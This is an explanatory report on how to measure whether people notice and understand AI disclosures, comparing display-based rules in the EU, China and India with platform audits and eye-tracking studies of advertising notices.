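# Measuring whether people notice and understand AI disclosures

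## What AI disclosures are and how one can fail

An AI disclosure is a message telling people that AI made or altered a piece of content, or that they are dealing with an AI system rather than a person. Disclosures now appear under videos and pictures on social media, beside some news stories and at the start of customer-service chats. Synthetic images, voices and text have become cheap to make and hard to tell from the real thing, so platforms have adopted disclosures as policy, and the European Union and a growing number of governments require some of them.

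An AI disclosure is meant to inform people, and checking whether it did is much harder than checking that a label is present. A company can confirm that a post has a label without knowing whether anyone saw it, and someone who did see it may have drawn a false conclusion from it. Regulators, platforms and researchers disagree about how to measure a disclosure's success. Most of the disagreement is about whether to measure what appears on the screen, what people look at, what they remember, or what they go on to believe and do.

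### Three kinds of disclosure

An AI label is a visible or audible disclosure attached to a piece of content. For example, TikTok shows the words "AI-generated" with some videos. The wording varies between platforms. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on how newsrooms could show readers the AI's part in a story, lists Meta's "AI Info", which expands to show more detail, and YouTube's broader "Altered or synthetic content". TikTok uses a separate wording for videos whose creators applied the label themselves.

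A provenance record is information, stored with a file, about how someone made and edited it. For example, OpenAI normally adds metadata to images made with ChatGPT, using the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that writes an open standard for such records. C2PA's records are publicly known as Content Credentials. OpenAI also embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in the image itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these techniques, describes the metadata as containing the file's origin, any edits, and a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if someone tampers with the entries. A watermark holds far less, sometimes only a reference number that leads back to the full record, but it can survive handling that strips out metadata.

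An AI-identity notice tells someone that they are talking to an AI system and not a person. A common example is a line at the top of a bank's help window that reads "You are chatting with an AI assistant". Some notices are harder to miss. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used a card shown before the conversation and a banner that stayed in place throughout it.

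### From a record to something a person can see

A friend who receives the lighthouse picture will see only a lighthouse unless their software finds the record, reads it, checks the signature and displays the result. An ordinary photo viewer may do none of this. Reading a watermark requires a decoder, which its owner may keep private. The metadata may already be gone, because platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove it, and a screenshot doesn't copy it.

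OpenAI runs a public page where anyone can upload an image and check it for the company's marks. The page helps people who already doubt a picture and are willing to upload it. Everyone else relies on their app to show a label, and OpenAI concedes that "labels only help where people encounter them".

*Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) distinguishes invisible marks, which are meant for machines, from visible labels, which are meant for an audience. A label may have no connection to a mark, as when an uploader adds one by ticking a box. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes the same distinction, assigning machine-readable marking to the companies that provide AI systems and visible labelling to those that use them.

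Content Credentials and visible labels are only loosely connected. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted the same image, made in Microsoft Designer with Content Credentials attached, on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label they recorded appeared after the uploader had opted in to it. TikTok (2024) had announced almost two years earlier that it was starting to read Content Credentials in uploads and label the content automatically, so even a platform that can do this may not show a label every time.

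Disclosures also vary in how much they show. In its guidance for designers, C2PA recommends four levels of detail: a small icon, a short summary that includes who signed the record, a full history of edits, and a forensic view for investigators. A viewer who never taps the icon sees only the icon.

### The steps between a rule and an informed person

Researchers who study safety warnings, such as those on pesticides and machinery, have long divided this problem into stages. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) summarises their standard model, in which a warning must attract a person's attention, hold it, be understood, be remembered, fit with the person's beliefs and motivate them before it can change their behaviour. Failure at any stage can prevent all the later ones. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), the computer-security researcher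 Lorrie Cranor adapted the model to on-screen alerts and notices, which are similar to AI disclosures. An AI disclosure must be present and appear on screen, and the person must then look at it, read it, understand it, remember it and use it.

If someone uploads an AI-made video of a flooded high street without ticking the box to disclose it, and the platform finds no record that it was made with AI, the disclosure is absent. To a viewer who lives two towns away, the video looks exactly like a genuine one.

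A label can be present but not visible. It may be in a description that the viewer has to expand, behind a menu, or covered by the app's buttons. Similarly, a spoken label can't be heard when the phone is on mute.

Next, the viewer has to notice the label, but it is in a corner, the water is in the middle, and the viewer scrolls on after three seconds. Cranor points out that designers easily overlook this failure because the system worked as designed. Her example is the padlock that web browsers show for secure connections, which some regular users had never noticed. She places messages on a scale from active ones, which interrupt a person until they respond, to passive ones, which are easy to ignore. Most AI labels are near the passive end. People also stop noticing what they see every day.

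People can also look at a label without taking it in, so eye-tracking data showing that they looked doesn't prove that they noticed it. People fail to read a label when the type is tiny, their glance is too short, or the label is an unfamiliar icon with no words.

People can misunderstand a disclosure in more than one way. Our viewer reads "Made with AI" and decides that there was no flood, when a resident had used an AI tool to brighten real footage. Or the viewer assumes that AI only brightened the footage, when the whole street is synthetic. C2PA advises designers against this phrase because it doesn't make clear whether AI made all or part of the content. Comprehension therefore means being able to say correctly what you can and cannot conclude from a disclosure, and knowing what you cannot conclude is harder.

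A disclosure can fail when a viewer forgets or misremembers it without noticing. By the next morning, the viewer may be able to describe the flood in a video to a neighbour but have forgotten the label, or may remember a label but attach it to the wrong video.

The last step is using the disclosure, and it fails when a viewer understands that AI made a video but forwards it as news anyway. Cranor separates understanding a message from knowing what to do about it, and recommends that warnings include instructions, which AI labels usually lack. Failure is hardest to define at this step because sometimes the right response is to do nothing. For example, someone who understands the label on a cartoon cat and laughs anyway has made no mistake.

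Cranor cautions against treating the sequence as strictly linear, since people skip and repeat steps. Someone may recognize a synthetic video by its odd shadows and never need the label, or go back to look for a label after reading the comments. A failure at one step also doesn't always stop the process. A viewer who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" can remember that meaning and act on it for years.

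### A worked example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, a platform shows AI-made posts 1,000 times, and a label appears in 600 of those views. Viewers look at the label in 240 of the 600 views (40%) and understand it in half of those, or 120. The platform can truthfully report 60% compliance, even though the label informed the viewer in only 12% of views.

Changing one rate at a time shows where the losses are.

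| Invented case | Label on screen | Viewer looks | Viewer understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 240 | 120 |
| Every post carries a label | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Twice as many viewers look | 600 | 480 | 240 |
| Every post carries a label, but only 24% of viewers look | 1,000 | 240 | 120 |

Reaching 100% compliance helps less here than doubling the number of people who look at the label. The bottom row shows that if people pay less attention to labels as they become more common, a platform could go from 60% to 100% compliance without informing any more people.

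The example also shows why results from different kinds of test are hard to compare. A compliance audit, which checks for labels without involving viewers, would give 60%. An eye-tracking study of labelled posts would give 40%. An experiment that showed everyone the label and asked what it meant might or might not give 50%, because people told to look are a different group from people who looked on their own. Multiplying rates from three separate studies is therefore not a reliable way to get the figure that matters.

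The 12% figure doesn't account for two things. Some viewers in the other 880 views will have recognised AI content without help from a label, so the share of people who knew could be higher. And in the 400 views without a label, viewers who were used to seeing labels may have taken the absence of one as a sign that the post was real, which is called the implied authenticity effect.

The main schools of thought would judge a disclosure's success at different steps in this chain. One requires only that the disclosure appear on screen in the prescribed form, since that is the last step a company fully controls. Another requires that people look at it. Researchers who test memory and comprehension require that people can report the disclosure and explain it correctly. Others ask whether it improved people's beliefs and choices. Sceptics doubt that enough people reach the end of the chain for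 disclosure to do much good, whichever step one measures.

### How far the comparison with advertising goes

The chain comes from research on warnings, but a good warning is designed to interrupt, and its reader has a hazard to avoid. Advertising research is a closer source of methods for studying AI disclosures. *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviews research on sponsored content, meaning brands or brand messages that a sponsor pays to have built into editorial material, such as a product in a film, a magazine feature that is really an advertisement, or a paid blog post. The remedy was a short notice, such as the sentence "This program contains product placement" or a small "PP" logo shown for a few seconds. Viewers were there for the programme, so researchers learned to ask first whether anyone was aware of the notice, and they varied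 its wording, timing and duration.

In Wojdynski and Evans's model of how people respond to covert advertising, responses depend largely on whether people realise that they are looking at an advertisement. An AI label in a social feed is in much the same position as the "PP" logo. It is small, it competes with something the person wants to watch, and whoever attached it may not mind if it goes unseen.

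AI disclosures resemble advertising disclosures less once the viewer has read the notice. "Advertisement" means that somebody paid for the content and wants to sell something, and a viewer who understands this knows roughly how to respond, by discounting the praise. "AI-generated" describes only how the content was made. A clinic that drafts an accurate leaflet with a chatbot and a swindler who fakes a doctor's endorsement with AI could both receive the label, and Germani and Spitale argue that it gives no information about truth or intent in either case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly distinguish between disclosing what a chatbot is and disclosing what it is trying to do. An AI-identity notice discloses only the first, whereas an advertising notice discloses intent.

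AI involvement also comes in degrees. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, contrast a human-written text lightly edited with AI tools and a text that a language model wrote from a short prompt, and observe that a single generic label doesn't distinguish between them. Sponsorship has grey areas too, such as a blogger who received a free camera, but one can usually establish whether money or goods changed hands. No comparable fact determines how much AI use makes a photograph "AI-generated".

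A researcher can therefore reuse, with few changes, advertising's techniques for finding out whether people noticed a label, but the comprehension questions need more work. In an advertising study, the correct answer is "this is an advertisement", and the sensible reaction follows from it. In a study of AI labels, someone has to decide beforehand what the label was supposed to convey about each post, and whether a viewer who understood it should have trusted the post any less.

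## The case for judging a disclosure by how it is displayed

A regulator can avoid deciding what viewers should conclude from a label by judging only what appears on the screen. On this view, a disclosure succeeds when the required words appear in the required place for the required time, and reading them is up to the viewer.

An inspector with a screenshot can measure a label in a minute, and a second inspector should get the same answer. A test on viewers takes much longer, and its result depends on who took part, what else was on the screen and how closely they paid attention. A company that runs its own test can also choose the participants, the task and the questions, and with enough freedom over these it could get almost any label to pass.

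Design rules treat companies alike if they display a disclosure in the same way. Suppose a gardening channel and a gaming channel put the same label in the same corner of their videos, but the gardening channel's viewers have poorer eyesight. A regulator who counted how many viewers noticed the label might pass the gaming channel and fail the gardening channel.

Companies can also know before they publish whether they comply. The European Commission (2026) recommends its Code of Practice to companies as a "straightforward, predictable, and legally certain" way to show compliance. China's regulators issued a detailed technical standard for a similar reason, according to Geopolitechs, the newsletter that translated it (*China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*). Companies there had complained that vague rules gave them nothing to work from.

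Finally, design rules can cover enormous volumes of content. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) that major Chinese AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months of the country's rules. Software can check billions of files for a label, but nobody could test more than a small fraction of them on viewers.

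### What the EU requires

The Code's split between machine-readable marks and visible labels comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to add the marks. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to disclose deep fakes and some AI-written text to the people who encounter them. Article 50(5) requires all this information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than their first exposure. Article 50(1) sets a separate duty for chatbots.

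These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2), but this extension did not cover the visible labels that deployers must provide. Deployers don't have to label deep fakes they made before 2 August, but they must label older AI-written text if they publish it after that date.

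A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark alone. The European Commission expects people to be able to perceive the label without using special tools or taking any action to reveal it.

Someone has to judge whether content needs a label before anyone can measure the label. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In the Commission's examples, a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label as a deep fake. An advertisement that shows a real car against an AI-made background usually needs none either, but an AI image that makes a product look better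 than it is does. Text that informs the public on matters of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and an inspector can't tell from the screen whether that review happened.

### The instructions in the Code of Practice

The practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. Authorities will mostly check whether signatories have followed it. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

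Section 2 covers deployers. The main element of a visible label must be the letters "AI" in capitals of equal height, or the equivalent in a national language where the law requires it. Deployers can use a free EU icon or design an equivalent. The icon comes plain or with the word "generated" or "modified". The Code only encourages deployers to add these words, although icons with explanatory text did better in the Commission's user test.

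The label must be on the content itself, or look as though it is, in a spot that nothing else covers, such as the top right corner. People must be able to recognise it at once, without tapping anything. In a video, it must appear at the beginning, again at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. People join live streams partway through and share short clips, so many viewers would miss a label shown only at the start. Keeping the label up throughout is optional.

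Audio-only deep fakes need a short, plain-language spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders in longer pieces where appropriate. If the listener has a screen, as in a car, the deployer must also show a visual label. On text, the label can go near the headline.

Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional face lighter disclosure requirements. A streaming service can put the label beside the video frame, and a cinema can disclose a deep fake on the ticket or in a leaflet.

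An inspector can check much of this by eye, but the Code sets no minimum size, contrast or display time. Deployers can vary the label's size and style as long as it stays clear and distinguishable. So although the Code gives a list of instructions, it is not purely a design rule.

### Rules with numbers in them

China's mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 and is much closer to what advocates of design rules want. In the translation by Geopolitechs, the height of the label text on an image or video must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. A video label must appear at the edge or corner of the frame from the first frame and stay for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. The wording must include "artificial intelligence" or "AI" together with "generation" or "synthesis". A sound file can carry a spoken label or a rhythm of short,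 long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

For an upright phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the rule requires letters at least 54 pixels tall. A label of that height and 300 pixels wide would cover less than 1% of the frame. In October 2025, India's government proposed that labels cover at least 10% of the visual area and that audio clips carry disclaimers during their first 10%. On the same video, a label spanning the full width of the screen would have to be at least 192 pixels tall.

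India dropped the 10% rule from the final version, announced in February 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the rules now require synthetic content to be "clearly and prominently labelled". Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reported that observers believe the looser standard allows for technical and creative differences.

The EU made a similar retreat, dropping two figures that were in the first draft of its Code. Independent experts led the drafting. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) included, as one option for live video in creative works, showing the icon for at least five seconds. It also required repeated disclaimers for deep-fake audio of 30 seconds or more.

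| Rule | Size of a visible label | Time on screen | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, in force since September 2025 | Text at least 5% of the shortest side | At least 2 seconds | Spoken label or Morse rhythm |
| EU Code, first draft, December 2025 | No number | At least 5 seconds, as one option for live creative video | Repeated disclaimers in longer formats, with a threshold of 30 seconds |
| EU Code, final, June 2026 | No number | Long enough for people to notice | Disclaimer at the start, reminders where appropriate |
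| India, draft, October 2025 | At least 10% of the visual area | No number | Disclaimer during the first 10% |
| India, final, February 2026 | "Prominently labelled" | No number | No number |

A fixed numerical requirement suits some content badly. A band covering a tenth of a news photograph may be tolerable, but on a short film it would be a nuisance. But if a regulator replaces the number with "prominent" or "clear", companies lose some of the certainty that made design rules attractive.

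### How a compliance audit works

To measure how often platforms label AI content, an auditor needs items known to be AI-made. The simplest way to get them is to generate them, since nobody can reliably pick out every AI image in a live feed. The auditor uploads the items, looks at each post as an ordinary user would, and divides the number of labeled posts by the total.

In a three-week test before the EU's labelling duties applied, the news publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content made with their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings, and Google and LinkedIn did not respond.

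That is strong evidence that platforms were failing to do what they had promised, but weaker evidence about how much of the AI content in people's feeds is labelled, because the auditor chooses the mix of posts. Indicator found that TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool and no other AI videos. If 20 of 100 test videos came from that tool, TikTok would score 20%, and if 60 did, it would score 60%, even though it labelled videos in the same way. To measure what users see, an audit would need the same mix of tools that people use, and few outsiders know that mix.

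The denominator also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to label deep fakes, and hosting someone else's video doesn't by itself make a platform a deployer. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, and prominent labels are one way to do so. A platform's 33% is therefore not a rate of compliance with Article 50. To measure compliance, an auditor would have to collect deep fakes that professionals had posted since August 2026 and exclude obviously unreal videos such as the flying sphinxes.

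Audit results also depend on how the auditor uploads the file. Ticking the disclosure box tests whether the platform displays the uploader's declaration, while leaving it unticked tests whether the platform can recognise AI content unaided. Uploading a screenshot makes recognition even harder. A single average across these tests would not show how the platform performs on any of them.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as a label. A label that appears only after a tap wouldn't satisfy the Commission's guidelines. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance records but sometimes use them only internally. An auditor who asked a platform for its database of detected AI content could therefore get a much higher labeling rate than one who looked at the posts. The same post may also look different in a phone app and on a website,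 so an audit report should give the device, the country and whether the auditor was signed in.

A small check of YouTube in October 2026 had several of these problems. On 14 October, *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the company had begun labelling such music on its music service and in its main app. Two weeks later, a check described in Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) found no label on any of nine uploads by three acts that the music press had reported as AI-made. The check covered only web pages, viewed while signed out, and YouTube was still introducing the labels. It also had no positive control, meaning a track known to have a label, to show that the method could find one. *The Label That Isn't There* acknowledges these limits. YouTube may have failed to label the songs, or the labels may have appeared somewhere the check didn't cover.

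An audit needs ordinary photographs and human-made videos as well as AI-made posts, so that the auditor can count both wrong and missing labels. If it included only AI-made posts, a platform that labels everything would score 100%.

Platforms are still changing their rules, so audits date quickly. On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that creators on Instagram and Facebook must label realistic AI-made images, video and audio. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that when Meta detects a post missing a required label, it limits the post's reach and tells the creator, who can either add the disclosure or ask for a review. Meta will stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Obviously unreal content and lightly edited images need no label. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, saw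 this as putting more of the responsibility on creators.

Under such a policy, auditors will get different answers depending on whether they count posts or views. If Meta shows unlabelled posts to fewer people, the share of AI-content views that carry a label rises even if no creator adds one. That may be an improvement for users, but it depends on Meta detecting AI content, and posts that escape detection keep their full reach.

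Nobody seems to have published an audit as broad as Indicator's since the EU rules took effect. China's published figures don't fill the gap because they leave out how many items should have been labeled. Xinhua reported that leading social media platforms had put prominent labels on more than 220 million AI-made items. That could be most of the items that needed a label, but if the total was two billion, the platforms missed almost nine in ten. The same report described a trade in removing labels, with basic tools on sale for 9.9 yuan, about $1.40.

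### Where the display rules depend on viewers

The European Commission's Code requires a label to stay visible for long enough "to be noticed under normal exposure conditions". That depends on what people notice, so an inspector who times a label at one and a half seconds can't tell from the timing alone whether that is long enough.

The rules follow this pattern throughout. The European Commission interprets "clear" information as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and a label fails if people can easily miss it in normal conditions. The audience's needs also count, including those of children and people with disabilities. China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, the regulation behind the technical standard, defines explicit labels as ones that users can clearly perceive. The 5% and the two seconds are the Chinese regulators' estimate of what that requires.

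An estimate of this kind can be badly wrong for a particular screen. On a phone display 7 centimetres wide, the smallest text the standard allows on a full-width upright video is 3.5 millimetres tall, which is easy enough to read. If the app shows the same video in a grid three across, the letters shrink to about 1.2 millimetres. The label still meets the rule, because the rule sets text size in proportion to the video. The time limit has a similar weakness. A two-second label at the start of the flood video would disappear while a viewer who stays for three seconds was still looking at the water.

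Defenders of display rules can reasonably reply that officials routinely judge whether things are legible or prominent without running an experiment. That is enough for the worst cases, such as a disclosure in the terms of use, which is plainly easy to miss. Ordinary cases are harder. Two careful inspectors could disagree about a small white icon that appears on a busy video for a second and a half, and this weakens the best argument for judging by display, which was that inspectors would agree.

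A better reply is that a regulator can test a design on people once and then check only that companies use it properly. The Commission partly did this by testing its icon before releasing it. But deployers choose the label's size, colour and exact position, and can replace the icon with their own. An icon that people notice easily in a test may be much harder to notice in pale grey at the edge of a crowded screen.

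The Code gives providers more to do on this point than deployers. Providers must test their marking and detection tools under realistic conditions, both before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. The tools count as effective only if people can access and understand the results. The Code requires a "user-based assessment" of this but sets no numerical target, and user panel studies are optional. These provisions cover people who choose to check a file, not those who scroll past a label.

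Deployers have no equivalent duty. Those who regularly make deep fakes must have a process to verify that they follow the design and placement rules. They must review their practice, fix labels that someone credibly reports as missing or wrong, and take into account that some of their audience may be children, elderly or unfamiliar with AI. No measure requires them to show a label to viewers and ask whether they saw it, and the Commission's guidelines don't add such a requirement. A company that hasn't signed the Code could offer either viewer tests or a comparison with the Code's design rules as evidence that its labels work.

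According to the Code itself, following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A deployer could obey every design instruction and still break Article 50(5) because people easily overlook the label. An authority that focuses on whether signatories followed the Code is unlikely to discover this, since nobody has to collect evidence of whether people notice the label.

The experts who led the drafting knew that such evidence existed. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues asked for research that could inform a common icon, including studies of advertising labels that used eye-tracking, experiments, surveys or focus groups. The final Code includes the icon but sets no minimum time on screen, which eye-tracking could help to determine. Regulators could still judge labels by their display if the minimum came from measurements. If experiments showed that nine in ten phone users found the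 icon within four seconds of a video starting, the Code could require it to stay on screen for four seconds, and any inspector could check that. Without a figure, each deployer decides how long is enough, including deployers whose videos are more effective when viewers don't notice the label.

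## The case for judging a disclosure by whether people look at it

To set a minimum time on screen from evidence, a regulator would need to know how long people take to look at a label. Advertising researchers already record this with eye-tracking, which follows where a person looks from moment to moment. Bartosz Wojdynski in the United States and Sophie Boerman and Eva van Reijmersdal in the Netherlands, among others, use it to see whether people look at the notices on sponsored content.

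Supporters of this test argue that people can't read a notice they don't look at, however good the wording. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens (2015), in *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types*, took this argument from the staged model used in research on warnings. On this view, testing whether people look at a disclosure can show that it fails, but not that it works.

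Researchers can also record what people look at without having to ask them. Earlier studies mostly asked viewers afterwards whether they had seen a notice, and Boerman and colleagues object that people who paid it little attention are unlikely to remember it. A "no" could therefore mean that the viewer never saw the notice or that they saw it and forgot. A "yes" is not much more reliable. In *Effects of disclosing influencer marketing in videos*, van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) showed 94 children a sponsored YouTube video with no notice, then asked them to pick from a list the text they had seen at the start. A quarter of the children failed to answer that they had seen none, and nearly all of these chose a text that had never appeared.

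Designers can also use gaze data to decide what to fix. Rewording a label won't help if people never look at it, and making it bigger probably won't help much if they look at it and still misunderstand.

### How researchers record a look

When people read, their eyes move in short, quick jumps (saccades) with pauses (fixations) in between, though the movement feels smooth. According to Marino (2017), the psychologist Edmund Burke Huey credited the French ophthalmologist Louis Émile Javal with first noticing this, in 1879. People take in fine detail only during fixations, and only from a small patch at the centre of their gaze.

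A typical laboratory eye tracker sits in or below a computer screen, so the participant wears nothing. It shines infrared light at the eyes and films the reflections. The researcher first calibrates it by having the participant look at a set of points or follow a moving dot, so that the software can match eye positions to spots on the screen. Some error always remains, which researchers report in degrees of visual angle. One degree is about 1.1 cm on the screen for someone sitting 65 cm away.

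The tracker then records where the person is looking, at rates of 60 to 250 samples a second in the studies below. Software groups consecutive samples in roughly the same place into a fixation and treats the fast movements between fixations as saccades. The researcher draws a box, called an area of interest, around the label, and the software counts the fixations inside it. In a scrolling feed, the box has to move with the post.

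Suppose five people watch a 15-second video with an AI label in the corner throughout. Eye tracking can measure the share of viewers who fixated the label at least once, the time to first fixation, and the total dwell time, meaning how long each viewer's eyes stayed on the label altogether.

| Invented viewer | First looks at the label after | Total time on the label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
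| B | never | 0 |
| C | 6.5 seconds | 0.60 seconds |
| D | never | 0 |
| E | 1.0 second | 0.09 seconds |

Three of the five viewers (60%) looked at the label, and they first looked after 3.5 seconds on average. Average dwell time is 0.2 seconds across all five viewers but 0.33 seconds among those who looked, so a report has to specify which average it gives. Time to first fixation excludes B and D, who never looked, so a label that hardly anyone looks at can still appear to catch the eye quickly. If the label had disappeared after two seconds, the minimum display time in China, only E could have seen it.

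### Choices that change the results

E's 90-millisecond glance counts because the table uses a minimum fixation of 80 milliseconds, as Boerman and colleagues did. With a minimum of 100 milliseconds, the same eye movements give a lower share who looked (40% instead of 60%) and a longer average time to first fixation (4.75 seconds instead of 3.5). Studies with different minimums are therefore not directly comparable, and neither minimum measures how long a person needs to understand an unfamiliar icon.

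The size of the box matters most for small labels. A tracker accurate to half a degree can record a look about 6 millimetres from its true position on a screen 65 cm away, so someone looking at a one-centimetre badge may be recorded as looking beside it. Boerman and colleagues allowed for this by drawing each box with three times the area of the notice, which would leave a margin of nearly 4 millimetres on each side of that badge. A box this large is fairly safe in the corner of a television picture, but in a social feed the label often sits directly under the account name, and the box would count people who were only reading the name as having looked at the label.

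To check that children were looking at the notice itself, Van Reijmersdal and colleagues measured how long children who saw no notice looked at the spot where the others saw one. The average was 0.02 seconds, so nearly all the looking in the other groups was at the notice. A test of an AI label could make the same check with an unlabelled copy of the post.

Eye trackers also lose track of the eyes when people blink, turn away or sit badly, and they record any look during that gap as no look. *Invisible transparency* (Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2022), a German study of political advertisements on Facebook, kept only participants with a calibration error of at most one degree and at least 80% of the expected samples, which excluded 25 of 202 people. Among the rest, the tracker still missed about 4% of the samples. People viewed the feed for 90 seconds on average, so the tracker missed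 an average of nearly four seconds per person, while the average time on the disclaimer was about half a second.

Exclusions can also bias the sample. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), a study of a mock Instagram feed, excluded people who wore glasses because its eye tracker couldn't handle them, but accepted people who wore contact lenses. This probably ruled out some of the people who find small labels hardest to read.

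Laboratory studies are slow and tend to be small. Jost and colleagues cite a review of 136 eye-tracking studies in communication journals, which averaged 73 participants. Nearly two-thirds of the studies recruited only students. Webcam tracking lets hundreds of people take part at home on their own computers, because software estimates their gaze from an ordinary camera picture. But its errors often run to several degrees, and an error of four degrees is 4.5 cm on a screen 65 cm away. Tracking with that much error can show which post someone was looking at, but not whether they looked at a badge in its corner.

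### Television notices

A notice on television has a better chance of being seen than one in a feed, because the viewer can't scroll past it. Boerman and colleagues showed Dutch university students an episode of a police series, cut to just under eight minutes, in which Nescafé appeared on a coffee machine and later on a cup. Twenty-nine students saw no notice. The other 149 saw the "PP" logo, the sentence "This program contains product placement", or both, for six seconds in the upper right corner soon after the opening titles.

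Only four of the 50 students who got the logo (8%) looked at it, compared with 88% for the sentence and 94% for the combination. With a group that small, the true rate for the logo could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, which is still far below the other two. Broadcasters in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium used PP logos at the time. All three notices would have passed a check of how long they stayed on screen.

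It is less clear whether looking helped the viewers. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the episode had contained advertising. The average was 4.17 with no notice, 4.20 with the logo, 5.48 with the sentence and 5.04 with both. Boerman and colleagues conclude that the combination worked best, but they base this on a statistical model of an indirect path, in which people look at the notice, then look longer at the brand, then recognise the advertising. The average rating was slightly higher for the sentence alone than for the combination, but the difference was not statistically significant.

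In the same model, students who saw the sentence scored 1.19 points higher than students who saw the logo, after adjustment for factors such as gender and interest in coffee. The time people spent looking accounts for only 0.26 of those points. The rest is probably because the sentence tells viewers something that a two-letter logo doesn't.

A bigger problem with using fixations as the test is that people can look at a notice without remembering it or recognising the advertising any better. Smink, van Reijmersdal and Boerman (2017), in *Effects of brand placement disclosures*, showed 106 viewers a notice with both a sentence and a logo during a nine-minute programme that had bags of snacks in the background. Eye tracking showed that 91 of them looked at the notice, but 44 of those 91 did not report having seen it when asked afterwards. The notice improved recognition of the advertising only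 among people who had both looked at it and remembered it, by 1.15 points on a seven-point scale. Those who looked and forgot did no better than people who had never looked.

This doesn't prove that remembering a notice makes it work. Alert viewers are more likely to look at the notice, remember it and spot the snacks unaided, and viewers weren't randomly assigned to remember it. Smink and colleagues also moved the 15 viewers who never looked into the group without a notice, which further weakens the comparison. Still, it is hard to count a notice as seen when nearly half the people who looked at it can't report it a few minutes later.

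Defenders of eye-tracking can reply that a single fixation is too weak a test, and that dwell time is a better measure of whether people had time to read. In the children's study, the notice said that a named YouTuber had been paid by a brand to advertise its products in his video. That takes about 13 words, which an adult reading roughly four words a second would finish in a little over three seconds. The notice was always on screen for ten seconds. Children who saw it on a black screen before the video looked at it for an average of 5.3 seconds, while those who saw it over the opening of the video looked for an average of 2.2 seconds, too short for most of them to have finished it.

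Children who looked at the text longer recognised it better afterwards, and those who recognised it were more likely to understand that the video was sponsored. Van Reijmersdal and colleagues found no direct effect of timing on understanding, only this indirect one. The result is awkward for rules such as the EU's Code, which asks for a label at the beginning of a video, when it has to compete with the opening shots for attention. The letters "AI" take much less time to read than 13 words, and one fixation is probably enough. A single look is therefore better evidence that someone has read a two-letter label than that they have read a sentence, though it doesn't show that they know what the letters mean.

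### Labels on articles

Wojdynski and Evans's *Going Native* (2016) tested the wording and position of labels on native advertising, which is paid content that looks like the editorial material around it. In the first experiment, described in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 242 people read two online stories, one of them an advertisement. The advertisement had twelve versions, combining four label wordings with three positions on the page. Only 17 readers (7%) identified it as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to do so when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used phrases like "brand voice" or "presented by".

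In the second experiment, which used eye-tracking, 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, 90% at one in the middle and 60% at one at the bottom. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, had recommended the top for native advertisements in print. Wojdynski told Netimperative, a marketing news site, that publishers should avoid the top of the page, where the banner and navigation are, because readers don't look there.

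He may well be right, but the 90% figure doesn't prove it. Netimperative also mentions that the middle label sat in an outlined box. If the other two had no box, the experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the outline, and a regulator who moved a plain label to the middle of the page might see less improvement than expected.

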